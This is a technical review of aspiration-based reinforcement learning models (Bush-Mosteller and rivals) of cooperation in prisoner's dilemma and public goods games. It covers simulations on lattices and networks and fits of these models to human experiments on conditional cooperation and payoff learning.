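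Against a player who always cooperates, the learner mostly defected and earned more than 4.5 per round, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. Once it is used to getting 5 for defecting, a payoff of 3 falls short of its aspiration. Similarly, a habituated player among three unconditional contributors would discover free riding by accident, come to expect the resulting 2.2, and from then on find the 1.6 from full contribution unsatisfactory.

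The learner cooperated with tit for tat in only about half of all rounds and earned about 2.5. It did better with generous tit for tat, which forgives one defection in three, and cooperated with it most of the time. Two learners with slightly different parameters usually cooperated. When the opponent's β was small, the learner cooperated little but also avoided exploitation.

### How a mistake can end mutual defection

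In *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, Tanabe and Masuda (2012) worked out when one mistaken cooperation can end mutual defection between two players. The payoffs are 4 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Both players' aspirations have adapted to the payoff of 2, and β is infinite.

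If h = 0.1 and one player cooperates by mistake, that player earns 0 and lowers their aspiration level to 1.8, while the other earns 5 and raises theirs to 2.3. In the next round both defect and earn 2, which satisfies the first player and disappoints the second. The second player therefore cooperates and earns 0, and their aspiration level falls to about 2.04, while the first earns 5 and their level rises to about 2.14. Both levels are now above 2, so when the players next defect together, both are disappointed and switch to cooperation.

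With h = 0.3 the second player drops to 1.84 instead of 2.04, so only one player is ever dissatisfied with mutual defection. The two then take turns exploiting each other, with a round of mutual defection between turns, and average 2.25 instead of 4. Writing T for the payoff of a lone defector, S for that of a lone cooperator and P for mutual defection, Tanabe and Masuda show that a pair escapes if

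(1 − h)² > (P − S)/(T − P)

For their payoffs this means h below about 0.18. For those of Masuda and Nakamura it means h below 0.5.

A group of four behaves differently. Suppose all four are used to earning 1, β is infinite, and one player contributes by mistake. The other three earn 1.4 and raise their aspirations slightly above 1. In the next round everyone free rides and earns 1, which disappoints those three but satisfies the player who made the mistake. The three switch to contributing and earn 1.2, more than they expect, while the fourth earns 2.2. Everyone is now satisfied, so the three keep contributing and the player who made the mistake keeps free riding.

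At β = 3 this seldom works. With h = 0.1, the three players' disappointment is only 0.04 and raises their propensities to about 0.12, so the probability that all three contribute at once is about 0.2%. With h = 0.3 the probability is about 4%. Slower habituation makes recovery from free riding easier in pairs, but here it also makes the windfall too small to shift anyone's expectations.

### Whether these learners can spread

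Masuda and Nakamura tested whether a rule that works well between two learners can also spread among players who follow other rules. They started with 25 learners among 2,560 players whose choices depended only on the previous round. Players copied higher earners more often than lower earners, and there were no mutations. The learners took over the population in the run the paper presents and in a second run with more finely varied opponents.

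Tanabe and Masuda asked whether habituation can evolve in a population that starts without it. Each of their 500 players inherits a starting aspiration and a value of h. Each player plays 200 rounds with every other player, starting afresh each time and defecting in the first round. After each generation, one of two randomly chosen players copies the other's inherited values, which mutate slightly. The lower earner is more likely to copy. At first, h = 0 for everyone and all aspirations lie below 0, the lowest payoff.

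Without habituation, the population gets stuck defecting. Players with aspirations between 0 and 2 defect and earn 2 against each other. A Pavlov mutant with an aspiration between 2 and 4 would earn only 1.6 against them (for infinite β and very rare mistakes), because it keeps trying to cooperate. A population of Pavlov players would earn about 4 each, but no sequence of small, profitable changes leads there.

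Players with low aspirations and habituation (h) above zero start to cooperate with each other after a mistake, so h rises to about 0.15, close to the calculated limit of 0.18. Players who begin with higher aspirations cooperate sooner, and the average starting aspiration slowly climbs past 2. Cooperation from early in the game then spreads quickly. In five runs, average h passed 0.1 after about 26,000 generations and the average aspiration passed 2 after about 376,000. Only one player changes per generation, so these numbers are less extreme than they look.

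Once players start with aspirations between 2 and 4, they no longer need habituation, and h drifts. If habituation carries a cost, h falls again. Biologists call this pattern the Baldwin effect, in which learning lets individuals find a useful behaviour and evolution later makes it innate. Cooperation still evolved in all five runs at each moderate cost that Tanabe and Masuda tried, but it did not evolve reliably at high costs.

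Mistakes have to be rare but not absent. Without them, players with low aspirations never leave mutual defection, but with a mistake rate of 10%, they could invade a cooperative population.

This is good evidence that such learners can compete in pairs, but weaker evidence about public goods games. Each of these players keeps a separate aspiration and propensity for every partner, so it can cooperate with one while defecting against another, whereas a contributor to a common pool cannot exclude free riders.

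### Long-run theorems

Simulations cover only particular settings for a limited time, but several economists have proved what happens in the long run when aspirations change slowly and shocks are rare.

In the model of Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), two players each choose between two actions. A player always repeats an action whose payoff met their aspiration. If the payoff fell short, the player switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall, so they may also repeat the action (inertia). Each player's aspiration follows their past payoffs. In the working-paper version, *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*, Ray, Mookherjee and colleagues (1996) also apply occasional random shocks to the aspirations. If aspirations move slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both players in a prisoner's dilemma end up cooperating most of the time, wherever they began.

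The results for fixed aspirations suggest why. While aspirations barely change, a pair whose aspirations lie between the payoffs from mutual defection and mutual cooperation tends to settle into lasting cooperation. A shock can move a pair out of mutual defection and bring its aspirations into that range.

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, reached a less favourable conclusion for two players who instead keep their aspirations fixed through a long block of play, then adjust them towards the block's average payoff. The learning rule includes a little inertia, and small random disturbances occasionally change the players' states. Each steady state in which both players keep repeating their own actions is either Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without hurting the other, or a protected Nash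 equilibrium. *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998) defines a protected Nash equilibrium as one where any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff and cannot lower the other player's.

Mutual cooperation is efficient, and mutual defection is a protected equilibrium because a player who deviates by cooperating only helps the other. Both outcomes can therefore last, and the starting aspirations help determine which one does.

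In an earlier paper, *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) argued that players can settle into mutual defection if both aspire to exactly the payoff it gives them. One disturbance can then move them from cooperation to defection, but returning to cooperation takes two. As disturbances become rarer, the pair spends almost all its time defecting, so their payoffs match their aspirations. Izquierdo and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulations with low fixed aspirations.

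The two conclusions are compatible because the disturbances have different effects. In the model of Bendor and colleagues, a player who cooperates by accident gives the partner an unexpectedly high payoff, but the partner's aspiration does not change until the block ends. In the model of Karandikar and colleagues, aspirations move every round and are also subject to shocks, so both players' aspirations can rise above the payoff from mutual defection.

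### From the theorems to groups of four

Neither result covers a Bush-Mosteller player with habituation. Karandikar and colleagues' players have no propensity and always repeat a satisfying action, whereas a satisfied Bush-Mosteller player with p = 0.6 may well do something else next time. Setting β to infinity removes that difference, but it also removes the inertia, since every disappointment then causes a switch.

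The 1994 paper comes closer, and Bendor and colleagues point out that the Bush-Mosteller rule meets their assumptions about learning. But aspirations in their model are fixed during play. The proof relies on a satisfying action gaining probability at some minimum rate, which makes it possible for players to repeat that action forever. With habituation, the gap between payoff and aspiration closes as they repeat it, so the rate falls to zero and each player keeps a small chance of choosing another action, like the 1% in the example with h = 0.5.

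The number of players matters at least as much. Bendor and colleagues warn that their results weaken in larger groups, because one defection hurts each of the others less and more players must coordinate to restore cooperation. Both effects appear in a public goods game with eight players and the multiplier still at 1.6. One free rider lowers each other player's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.4. The first step of the recovery is for everyone to free ride in the next round. With β = 3 and aspirations at 1.6, the chance of this is about 1.3%, compared with 55% in the group of four.

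Siallagan (2013), in *Aspiration-Based Learning Shaped by Sharing Mechanism and Its Applications*, lets players share information about their aspirations. The thesis includes a public goods game, and Siallagan reports that sharing can improve results in social dilemmas. However, giving players information about each other changes the model considerably.

Even a direct extension of the 2001 theorem to four players would not guarantee full contribution. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator earns less than under mutual defection, so permanent exploitation cannot be a steady state. In the four-player game, three contributors who support a free rider earn 1.2 each, more than the 1 that free riding would guarantee them. This outcome is also Pareto-efficient, because full contribution would cut the free rider's payoff from 2.2 to 1.6, so it meets the same conditions as full contribution.

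## Learners on a lattice or a network

In a group of four, everybody shares one pool, but on a network each player's neighbours have neighbours of their own, so the people whose choices affect one another don't form a closed group. Much of the evidence for moody conditional cooperation comes from network experiments in which people play a prisoner's dilemma with all their neighbours at once and have to make the same choice towards each of them.

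### How a game with neighbours resembles a public goods game

The resemblance is exact in the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give each neighbour a benefit b, while a defector does neither. A player's average payoff per neighbour is bf − ca, where a is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and f is the share of neighbours who cooperate.

The payoff in the four-player public goods game is 1 − 0.6a + 1.2f. The constant 1 has no effect on learning if the aspiration level shifts by the same amount. Without the constant, the game is a donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.6, in which all four players are neighbours of one another.

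In other prisoner's dilemmas, how much a player loses by cooperating depends on the neighbours. Ezaki and colleagues use payoffs of 5 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. If a fraction f of the neighbours cooperate, a cooperator averages 3f and a defector 1 + 4f, so cooperating lowers a player's average payoff by 1 when no neighbour cooperates and by 2 when they all do. In the public goods game, cooperating always lowers the payoff by 0.6.

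People also behave similarly in the two settings. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues placed 169 volunteers on a 13 × 13 lattice, each with eight neighbours. Cooperation began above 50%, fell for about 25 rounds and then stayed near 20%, a level typical of public goods experiments. Most players showed the moody pattern, which Grujić and colleagues named.

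When the experimenters moved everyone to a new position after each round, cooperation stayed at about 20%, and players responded to what their neighbours had done very differently than they did when their neighbours were fixed. A Bush-Mosteller player would react to the last payoff in the same way whether or not the neighbours changed. Bush-Mosteller learning can therefore explain the difference only through the history that fixed neighbours share.

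### A hundred learners on a lattice

Ezaki and colleagues simulated 100 learners on a 10 × 10 lattice whose opposite edges join, so each player has four neighbours. A player's payoff is the average over the four games. The players have a fixed aspiration level, start with a cooperation probability of 0.5 and play 25 rounds. They do the opposite of what they intended in 20% of their choices.

Mistakes are so frequent that a player cooperates 20% of the time even when p = 0, and only 80% of the time when p = 1. That 20% minimum happens to be the level at which cooperation settled among the volunteers, so a similar level in the simulations would be weak evidence for the model.

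The payoffs below show which outcomes satisfy a player at a given aspiration level.

| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |

At aspiration levels of both 0.5 and 1.5, cooperation fell for about 20 rounds and then levelled off, roughly as it does among people. Over a wider range of settings, Ezaki and colleagues found frequent cooperation when β was large and A was below about 1.

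Sensitivity (β) matters here because defectors earn more. When A = 0.5 and two of the four neighbours cooperate, a cooperator's stimulus at β = 0.2 is 0.20 and a defector's is 0.46, so defection gets more than twice the reinforcement. At β = 3, both stimuli are above 0.99, and early cooperators become as committed as early defectors. In a rough calculation that treats neighbours as independent, cooperation settles at about 25% for β = 0.2 and about 44% for infinite β, so cooperation described as "frequent" can still be below half.

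Cooperation was also fairly common, at around 40%, when the aspiration level A was above about 2. At these levels, a defector needs at least two cooperating neighbours to be satisfied and a cooperator needs three or more, so players keep switching. When A is between 1 and 2, a defector is satisfied with one cooperating neighbour. In 59% of rounds, mistakes alone give a defector at least one such neighbour, so fewer defectors are disappointed enough to try cooperating.

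High cooperation and human-like responses occurred in different parts of this map. Conditional cooperation appeared when A was at most 1 and β was above about 0.25, and it weakened when A fell below 0. The moody pattern also requires that, when no neighbour has cooperated, players who have just cooperated are at least as cooperative as those who have just defected. This held only for A below 1. The two patterns therefore appeared together when A was between 0 and 1 and β was not too small.

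Higher aspirations reverse the human pattern here, as they did in the graded game. The table, calculated by hand from the published rule, gives the probability that a player with p = 0.5 and β = 0.4 cooperates in the next round, mistakes included.

| Last choice | Cooperating neighbours | Next round, A = 0.5 | Next round, A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 0 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| cooperate | 4 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
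| defect | 0 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| defect | 4 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

At A = 2, a player surrounded by defectors is twice as likely to cooperate after defecting as after cooperating. At A = 0.5, the response after defection still slopes downwards, but an observer would see a weaker slope because players who have just defected usually already have a low p. For a player who defected with p = 0.1, the values in the second-to-last column change from 0.44 and 0.22 to about 0.25 and 0.20, which is nearly flat.

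### Why the human pattern lies on the GRIM side

As before, the aspiration level determines whether a player with infinite β follows GRIM, which defects forever once exploited, or Pavlov, which switches actions after any failure. In the two-player game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, aspirations between 0 and 1 give GRIM and those between 1 and 3 give Pavlov.

Ezaki and colleagues use a two-player argument to explain why moody conditional cooperation has to resemble GRIM. After cooperating, a moody player cooperates again if the partner cooperated and defects otherwise, so the payoff of 3 must satisfy the player and the payoff of 0 must not. After defecting, the player makes the same next choice whatever the partner did, so the payoffs of 1 and 5 must have the same effect. If both disappointed the player, who would then return to cooperation, the aspiration would have to be above 5 and below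 3, which is impossible. Both must therefore satisfy the player, who defects again, and this requires an aspiration between 0 and 1.

With four neighbours, this version of GRIM is fairly forgiving. At A = 0.5, a cooperator stays satisfied unless all four neighbours defect.

The argument works only if being exploited pays less than mutual defection, but the two paid the same for the volunteers on the 13 × 13 lattice. They earned 7 cents from mutual cooperation, 10 cents from defecting against a cooperator and nothing from any neighbour who defected, so no aspiration level lies between the payoffs for being exploited and for mutual defection. A low positive aspiration comes close to GRIM, since at 20% cooperation all eight of a player's neighbours defect only about 17% of the time. But in those rounds a defector is just as disappointed as a cooperator. The moody pattern in that experiment would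 therefore have to come more from differences in how strongly payoffs reinforce each choice, or from shared history, than from GRIM's division between good and bad outcomes.

### A rival model that points to Pavlov

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, had already linked the moody pattern to Bush-Mosteller learning, but their players adjust three numbers, u, v and w, instead of a single propensity. After defecting, a player cooperates with probability u. After cooperating, the player does so again with probability v + wx, where x is the share of neighbours the player saw cooperate. The latest payoff changes u if the player had defected in the previous round, and changes v and w together if the player had cooperated.

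The simulated population had 1,000 players, with ten neighbours each on average, and payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5. With an aspiration of 0.5, which is on the Pavlov side and lies between the payoffs from mutual defection (0) and mutual cooperation (1), about 30% of players cooperated whatever the network. The three numbers settled at values compatible with lines fitted to experimental data. With an aspiration of −0.25, on the GRIM side, cooperation could survive only on fixed networks, and when links changed every round, the whole population ended up defecting.

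Ezaki and colleagues object that this model has the moody pattern built in. Because the same formula updates v and w at the same moments, each update shrinks the gap between them by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the size of the stimulus. With a learning rate of 0.1 and stimuli of 0.5, the gap halves in about 14 updates. Once v and w are equal, the probability of cooperating after cooperation is v(1 + x), which rises with x for any v above zero. If v is zero, the player never intentionally cooperates twice in a row. Any population that keeps cooperating intentionally will therefore show conditional cooperation after cooperation. The model also assumes no response after defection, because u does not depend on x.

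Players in this model also have to do more than those in the simpler model, because they must observe their neighbours and remember their own last two choices. Players in the simpler model have no conditional rule to learn, so a conditional pattern in their choices is more informative. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tanh stimulus with the Macy-Flache version that Cimini and Sánchez use, the Pavlov side still did not produce the human pattern.

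Cimini and Sánchez use the rival model to address a somewhat different question. They take it as given that people are moody conditional cooperators and ask which ways of adjusting behaviour would keep them so. They gave the same three numbers to players who imitate neighbours and to players who move towards the best reply to their neighbours' last choices. Best reply always ended in complete defection. Under imitation, usually one set of numbers survived in each run, and it differed from run to run. Only reinforcement learning led to stable values that did not depend on the starting point. Players had the same built-in pattern under every rule, so the pattern cannot explain why one rule did better than the others.

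Cooperation also persists in the model when some players never cooperate. When such players made up 20% of the population, cooperation fell from about 30% to 25%, and at 40% it fell to 20%. If these figures count everyone, the learners cooperated about as often as before, and the values they learned did not change.

The level of cooperation does not depend on the disputed assumption either. In a second paper, *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) gave players a single cooperation probability, as in the ordinary Bush-Mosteller model. When aspirations were between the payoffs from mutual defection and mutual cooperation, 30% to 40% of players cooperated. This held on random networks, lattices, networks with a few highly connected players, and two real networks of email and encryption users.

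The payoffs may explain this. With an aspiration of 0.5, a defector is satisfied on average once a third of its neighbours cooperate, while a cooperator needs two thirds. Disappointed defectors therefore raise cooperation when it is below one third, and satisfied defectors and disappointed cooperators lower it when it is above. Who is connected to whom has little effect on the balance, which a rough calculation puts at about 29% cooperation for ten neighbours.

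This second paper supports the claims about the level of cooperation and the small effect of networks, but it does not test whether the simpler players show the moody pattern. The results of Ezaki and colleagues are better evidence on that question, and they favour GRIM. But GRIM also has a weakness, because its players can get stuck in mutual defection. The simulated players keep cooperating partly because they so often cooperate by accident.

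### When fixed neighbours help

Evolutionary game theorists expect a fixed network to help cooperation, because cooperators can form clusters and benefit from one another. They call this network reciprocity. Most experiments with people have not found it. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), 24 people played local public goods games on one of five networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random network. The choice of network had no significant effect on average contributions.

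In a 2014 experiment, David Rand and colleagues did find an effect, but only when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeded the number of neighbours. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, tested whether Bush-Mosteller players would show the same effect. They placed 100 learners in a ring, each linked to the nearest k players, and had them play the donation game. Players kept their positions in one treatment and moved to random positions after each round in the other. They started with a cooperation probability of 0.8 and had β = 0.2. In the main comparison, A was 1 and players made mistakes 5% of the time.

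With two neighbours, players cooperated more when their neighbours stayed the same if b/c was 6, but not if it was 2. Ezaki and Masuda then varied the aspiration level, the rate of mistakes and the number of neighbours. At b/c = 2, the difference between treatments was small at every setting. At b/c = 6, it was clear over a fairly wide range of settings but shrank as the number of neighbours grew.

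They also measured clustering as the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates minus the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates. It tended to be positive where fixed neighbours helped cooperation and was about zero when players moved every round. The learners form these clusters without looking for cooperators.

A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours out of k earns bn/k − c, which reaches the aspiration level A when n is at least k(A + c)/b. With A = 1, c = 1, b = 6 and two neighbours, one cooperating neighbour is enough, so two adjacent cooperators can keep each other satisfied for many rounds. If the players move, each must find a new cooperator every time. With b = 2 instead, even two cooperating neighbours bring a cooperator only up to the aspiration level, so cooperation is never reinforced and nothing sustains clusters. With b = 6 and six neighbours, a cooperator needs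 more than two cooperating neighbours for any reinforcement, so a pair cannot sustain itself.

The condition also shows that the aspiration level matters, as well as b/c and k. In the first model of Cimini and Sánchez, b/c is 3 and players have ten neighbours, so fixed links should not help if only these values matter. They did not help at an aspiration of 0.5, where a cooperator needs seven cooperating neighbours, but they did at −0.25, where two are enough.

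### Why the conditional pattern survives on any network

Ezaki and colleagues found the same conditional and moody patterns on the lattice, on a random network where each player had four neighbours, and in separate groups of five. This does not conflict with the ring results. Players kept the same four partners throughout in all three cases, so the comparison varied who was linked to whom without varying whether the links lasted. It also examined how players respond to their neighbours, whereas Ezaki and Masuda compared how much players cooperate.

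A player's response depends very little on the network because it comes only through the player's own payoff, whether the game is played on a ring, on a lattice or in a single group. The network matters more for reaching a higher level of cooperation, because cooperators must meet other cooperators often enough to stay satisfied.

In *Local and global stimuli in reinforcement learning*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2021) had some players learn from their own payoffs and others from a stimulus that reflected the whole neighbourhood. Both groups behaved like moody cooperators, but only the players who learned from the neighbourhood stimulus sustained cooperation.

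No study has yet shown that a single aspiration level produces everything seen in people. In the main ring comparison at b/c = 6, mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 5. A = 1 lies between these payoffs, on the Pavlov side, while the moody pattern on the lattice requires an aspiration level on the GRIM side. Ezaki and Masuda report an advantage for fixed neighbours over a range of aspirations, but they did not measure the moody pattern in the same simulations.

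In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, b/c is 1.2/0.6 = 2, which is below each player's number of partners, three. If the ring results carry over to a single group, keeping the same partners should do little to raise contributions at this multiplier. The ratio exceeds three only when the multiplier is above 2.

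## Fitting the model to people in public goods experiments

The ring simulations suggest that keeping the same partners should do little to raise contributions when the multiplier is 1.6. But when Horita and colleagues had students play the four-player game, groups that stayed together contributed more than groups reshuffled after every round. The team then fitted the Bush-Mosteller rule and three rival models to the students' choices.

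### Two hundred students and four models

The participants were 200 undergraduates at Hokkaido University. Half kept the same three partners and half got new ones each round. Everyone played 20 rounds of the public goods game and 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, also in groups of four, without knowing how many rounds there would be. From the second round on, before choosing, they saw what everyone in their current group had chosen and earned in the previous round. Contributions declined in both treatments.

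Horita and colleagues fitted four models to the students' contributions. The conditional cooperation model predicts a player's contribution from what the others gave in the previous round, and the moody model adds the player's own last contribution. The other two are the graded Bush-Mosteller rule, with a fixed aspiration level, and the Roth-Erev rule. For each model, they chose the parameter values that made the actual contributions most likely. Each model made 1,900 predictions per treatment, predicting each contribution from the real history up to that point rather than from a simulated game.

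A model with more parameters can fit almost anything better, so the team compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the best parameter values and k is the number of parameters. Lower scores are better, and each extra parameter adds two points to the score. A score can be negative because the likelihood of a continuous quantity is a density, which can exceed 1. Only differences between scores within the same treatment are meaningful.

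| Model | Parameters | AIC, same partners | AIC, reshuffled partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 3 | 1316 | 757 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 5 | 715 | −160 |
| Bush-Mosteller | 5 | 820 | −218 |
| Roth-Erev | 3 | 745 | −222 |

Plain conditional cooperation fits worst in both columns. The moody model fits best with fixed partners, 105 points ahead of Bush-Mosteller, but with reshuffled partners it falls about 60 points behind both learning models. The two learning models fit the reshuffled data almost equally well, and Roth-Erev's four-point lead comes entirely from having two fewer parameters.

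Horita and colleagues conclude that the moody model and the two learning models have similar explanatory power in the public goods game. The AIC gap of 105 points is very large by the usual rules of thumb, but it probably overstates the evidence. AIC treats the 1,900 prediction errors as independent, although they come from 100 people who each chose repeatedly.

The size of the errors supports the authors' interpretation better. The published likelihoods imply a typical error with fixed partners of 7.3 yen for the moody model, 7.5 for Bush-Mosteller and 8.5 for plain conditional cooperation. With reshuffled partners, the errors are 5.8, 5.7 and 7.4 yen. The best models are therefore hard to tell apart in practice, and none is very accurate, since the endowment is only 25 yen.

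Still, the Bush-Mosteller rule does worse than the moody model when partners are fixed, the condition in which students had the most reason to respond to one another. A player who expects to meet the same people again may reward or punish them, and a rule based only on past payoffs leaves this out.

The learning models did better in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of them beat both conditional models in every treatment. As a further check, Horita and colleagues fitted a directional learning model to the public goods data, and it scored worse than all four of the other models. An earlier study had found support for directional learning using regressions, and they attribute the disagreement largely to the difference in method.

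### An aspiration level below every payoff

The fitted aspiration level is harder to reconcile with the usual account of the model. In both games and both treatments, the best-fitting level was below the smallest possible payoff, which is 10 yen, or 0.4 of the endowment, in either game.

According to the fitted model, no student was ever dissatisfied. The payoff affects how far the propensity moves, but only the contribution threshold X determines the direction.

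The table shows how this affects single updates, calculated by hand with β = 0.4 and X = 0.4. The player's p is 0.6 before giving 0.7 and 0.3 before giving 0.1. The two lower aspiration levels are illustrative, not fitted.

| Aspiration level | Gave 0.7, others 0.2 | Gave 0.7, others 0.8 | Gave 0.1, others 0.2 | Gave 0.1, others 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
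| −1 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

At A = 0.3, a player who gives 0.7 to a stingy group becomes more inclined to give. Even someone who gives everything and gets nothing from the others becomes slightly more inclined to give. So the fit doesn't support the idea that contributions fall because exploited contributors are disappointed. It also doesn't support the escape from mutual free riding that high aspirations make possible, or the contrast between GRIM and Pavlov, since both require disappointing outcomes. As Horita and colleagues point out, the fitted rule works much like the Roth-Erev rule, in which no payoff weakens the tendency to repeat an action.

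The result does not strictly contradict the simulations of Ezaki and colleagues, who found the human patterns with aspirations of up to 1 and gave no lower limit. But the examples they highlight have A = 0.9, where players are often disappointed. On the lattice, most of the conditional and moody patterns disappeared at A = −1, where every outcome was satisfying. How far A lies below the payoffs matters. In the table, more generous partners raise the next propensity after a large contribution by 0.12 at A = 0.9, 0.10 at A = 0.3 and only 0.06 at A = −1. Still, when Horita and colleagues simulated their fitted models, they got moody patterns like those of the students.

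Low aspirations also limit which contribution thresholds can produce a decline. If every outcome is satisfying, a player's propensity can fall only after a contribution below X. In a group where everyone starts at p = 0.5, with A = 0.3 and β = 0.4, contributions decline only if X is above about 0.48, by the approximation used earlier for groups with equal propensities. The simulated patterns were robust only for X between 0.1 and 0.4, so the settings that make simulated behavior most like people's may not be the ones that produce a decline.

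The last two columns of the table show a problem that no choice of parameters removes. The more the others give, the less inclined a Bush-Mosteller player becomes to give after making a small contribution. Among students who had just given half or less, however, next contributions were positively correlated with what the others had given, at 0.33 with fixed partners and 0.21 with reshuffled ones. The model can produce such a correlation only indirectly, for instance because everyone gives more in early rounds than in late ones.

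### One set of parameters for a hundred people

The low aspiration level may reflect the fitting procedure more than what students felt. Horita and colleagues estimated a single set of parameters for all 100 people in a treatment, including a single starting propensity. If half of those people always gave around 0.8 and the other half always gave around 0.2, nobody would be learning, but the model would still start them all at the same p. To predict the second round well, it would have to raise p for those who gave a lot and lower it for those who gave little, whatever they earned. Someone who gave 0.8 to partners averaging 0.2 would earn only 0.76, so an aspiration level above that would lower this person's p when it should rise. The best fit would have an aspiration level below the payoffs people received, even though satisfaction had nothing to do with their choices.

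Students differed in lasting ways. Those who cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma also contributed more in the public goods game, with a correlation of 0.28 among students with fixed partners and 0.58 among those with reshuffled partners. Students could also have been learning, but the fit cannot separate learning from these lasting differences. A useful comparison would be a pure habit model, in which p moves by a constant fraction towards the last action regardless of the payoff. The published comparison does not include one, so it is unclear how much of the learning models' success comes from payoffs and how much from tracking each person's usual behaviour.

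The students also saw their partners' choices on the screen, although the Bush-Mosteller rule assumes that players respond only to their own payoffs. Given a player's own contribution, the payoff can be calculated from the others' average contribution, and vice versa, because r = 1 − 0.6a + 1.2f. A student who thinks "they gave a lot, so I will too" and one who thinks "that paid well, so I will do it again" can therefore make very similar contributions. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to control what people see.

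### Separating payoffs from other people's choices

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, ran a public goods experiment with 616 participants in Lausanne. Groups of four stayed together for nine rounds with the usual multiplier of 1.6. After each round, some groups saw only their own earnings, some saw only what the group had contributed, some saw both and some saw neither.

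With payoff feedback alone, contributions fell by 3.6 percentage points per round, from 49% of the endowment to 18%. With social feedback alone, they fell by 1.9 points per round, from 47% to 29%. The difference of 1.7 points per round has a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.7.

Contributions fell 1.5 points per round faster in groups that saw both kinds of feedback than in groups that saw social feedback alone, even though anyone who understands the game can work out their earnings from the contributions. Adding social feedback to payoff feedback made no detectable difference.

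Before the main game, participants also played one round with computer players that chose at random. Contributing there helped nobody and cost the contributor money, but 82% contributed something and the average was 41% of the endowment. After the nine rounds with people, average contributions to the computers dropped to between 27% and 35%, with the largest drop among those who had seen their earnings. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* also reports learning in groups with random computer players, even with 12 players and even when each unit contributed returned 0.8 to the contributor.

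All this is good evidence that people learn from their payoffs. The finding that social feedback adds little to payoff feedback also fits the Bush-Mosteller rule. But the evidence does not show that people use this particular rule, because Roth-Erev players, directional learners, and people who simply work out from their earnings that contributing does not pay could all show the same decline. The Bush-Mosteller rule also does not predict a decline at every setting.

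About half of the decline remained when participants saw only the group's contributions, though some of them may have calculated their payoffs. Contributions also fell by roughly one point per round in groups with no feedback, where a Bush-Mosteller player would have nothing to learn from. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that these participants may have used the time to think and reread the instructions.

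They call the effect of social feedback negligible, but their data don't establish that. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster with social feedback than with none. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from about half a point slower to 2.2 points faster, so the social effect could be as large as the 1.7-point gap between payoff and social feedback.

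### The case for conditional cooperators

The rival explanation of the decline is that many people want to contribute if others do. They start out optimistic, discover that some group members give little, and cut back.

Much of the evidence comes from schedules in which people state how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. A meta-analysis cited in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) classifies 61% of people as conditional cooperators by this method and 19% as free riders. People fill in the schedule before receiving any payoff, so learning within the game cannot explain why conditional cooperators state higher contributions when the others' average is higher. A Bush-Mosteller player has only one propensity and would write the same amount in every row, apart from some noise.

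Critics reply that the schedules may reflect misunderstanding, as *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) argues. Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked their participants whether the contribution that maximises a player's earnings in a single round depends on what the others give, and only 25% correctly said that it does not. Someone who believes that it pays to match the others will fill in an upward-sloping schedule out of self-interest.

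In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some participants explicitly which strategies maximise individual and group income. This had no significant effect on their schedules or on their contributions and beliefs in a repeated game. If contributions were due only to confusion, this information should have reduced them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required participants to answer control questions correctly before playing. People then contributed more when grouped with humans than with computers, which the team attributes to social preferences. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in Wang and colleagues' second study still gave the wrong answer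 to a question much like Burton-Chellew and Guérin's. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that the study had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so nobody can tell whether the extra questions reduced confusion. Wang and colleagues have defended their conclusion in a reply to Fosgaard and Wengström.

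Evidence from how play changes over time is also divided. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, used data from 237 published games to argue for payoff learning. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with a version where players had little information, and concluded that simple learning cannot produce the dynamics usually attributed to conditional cooperators.

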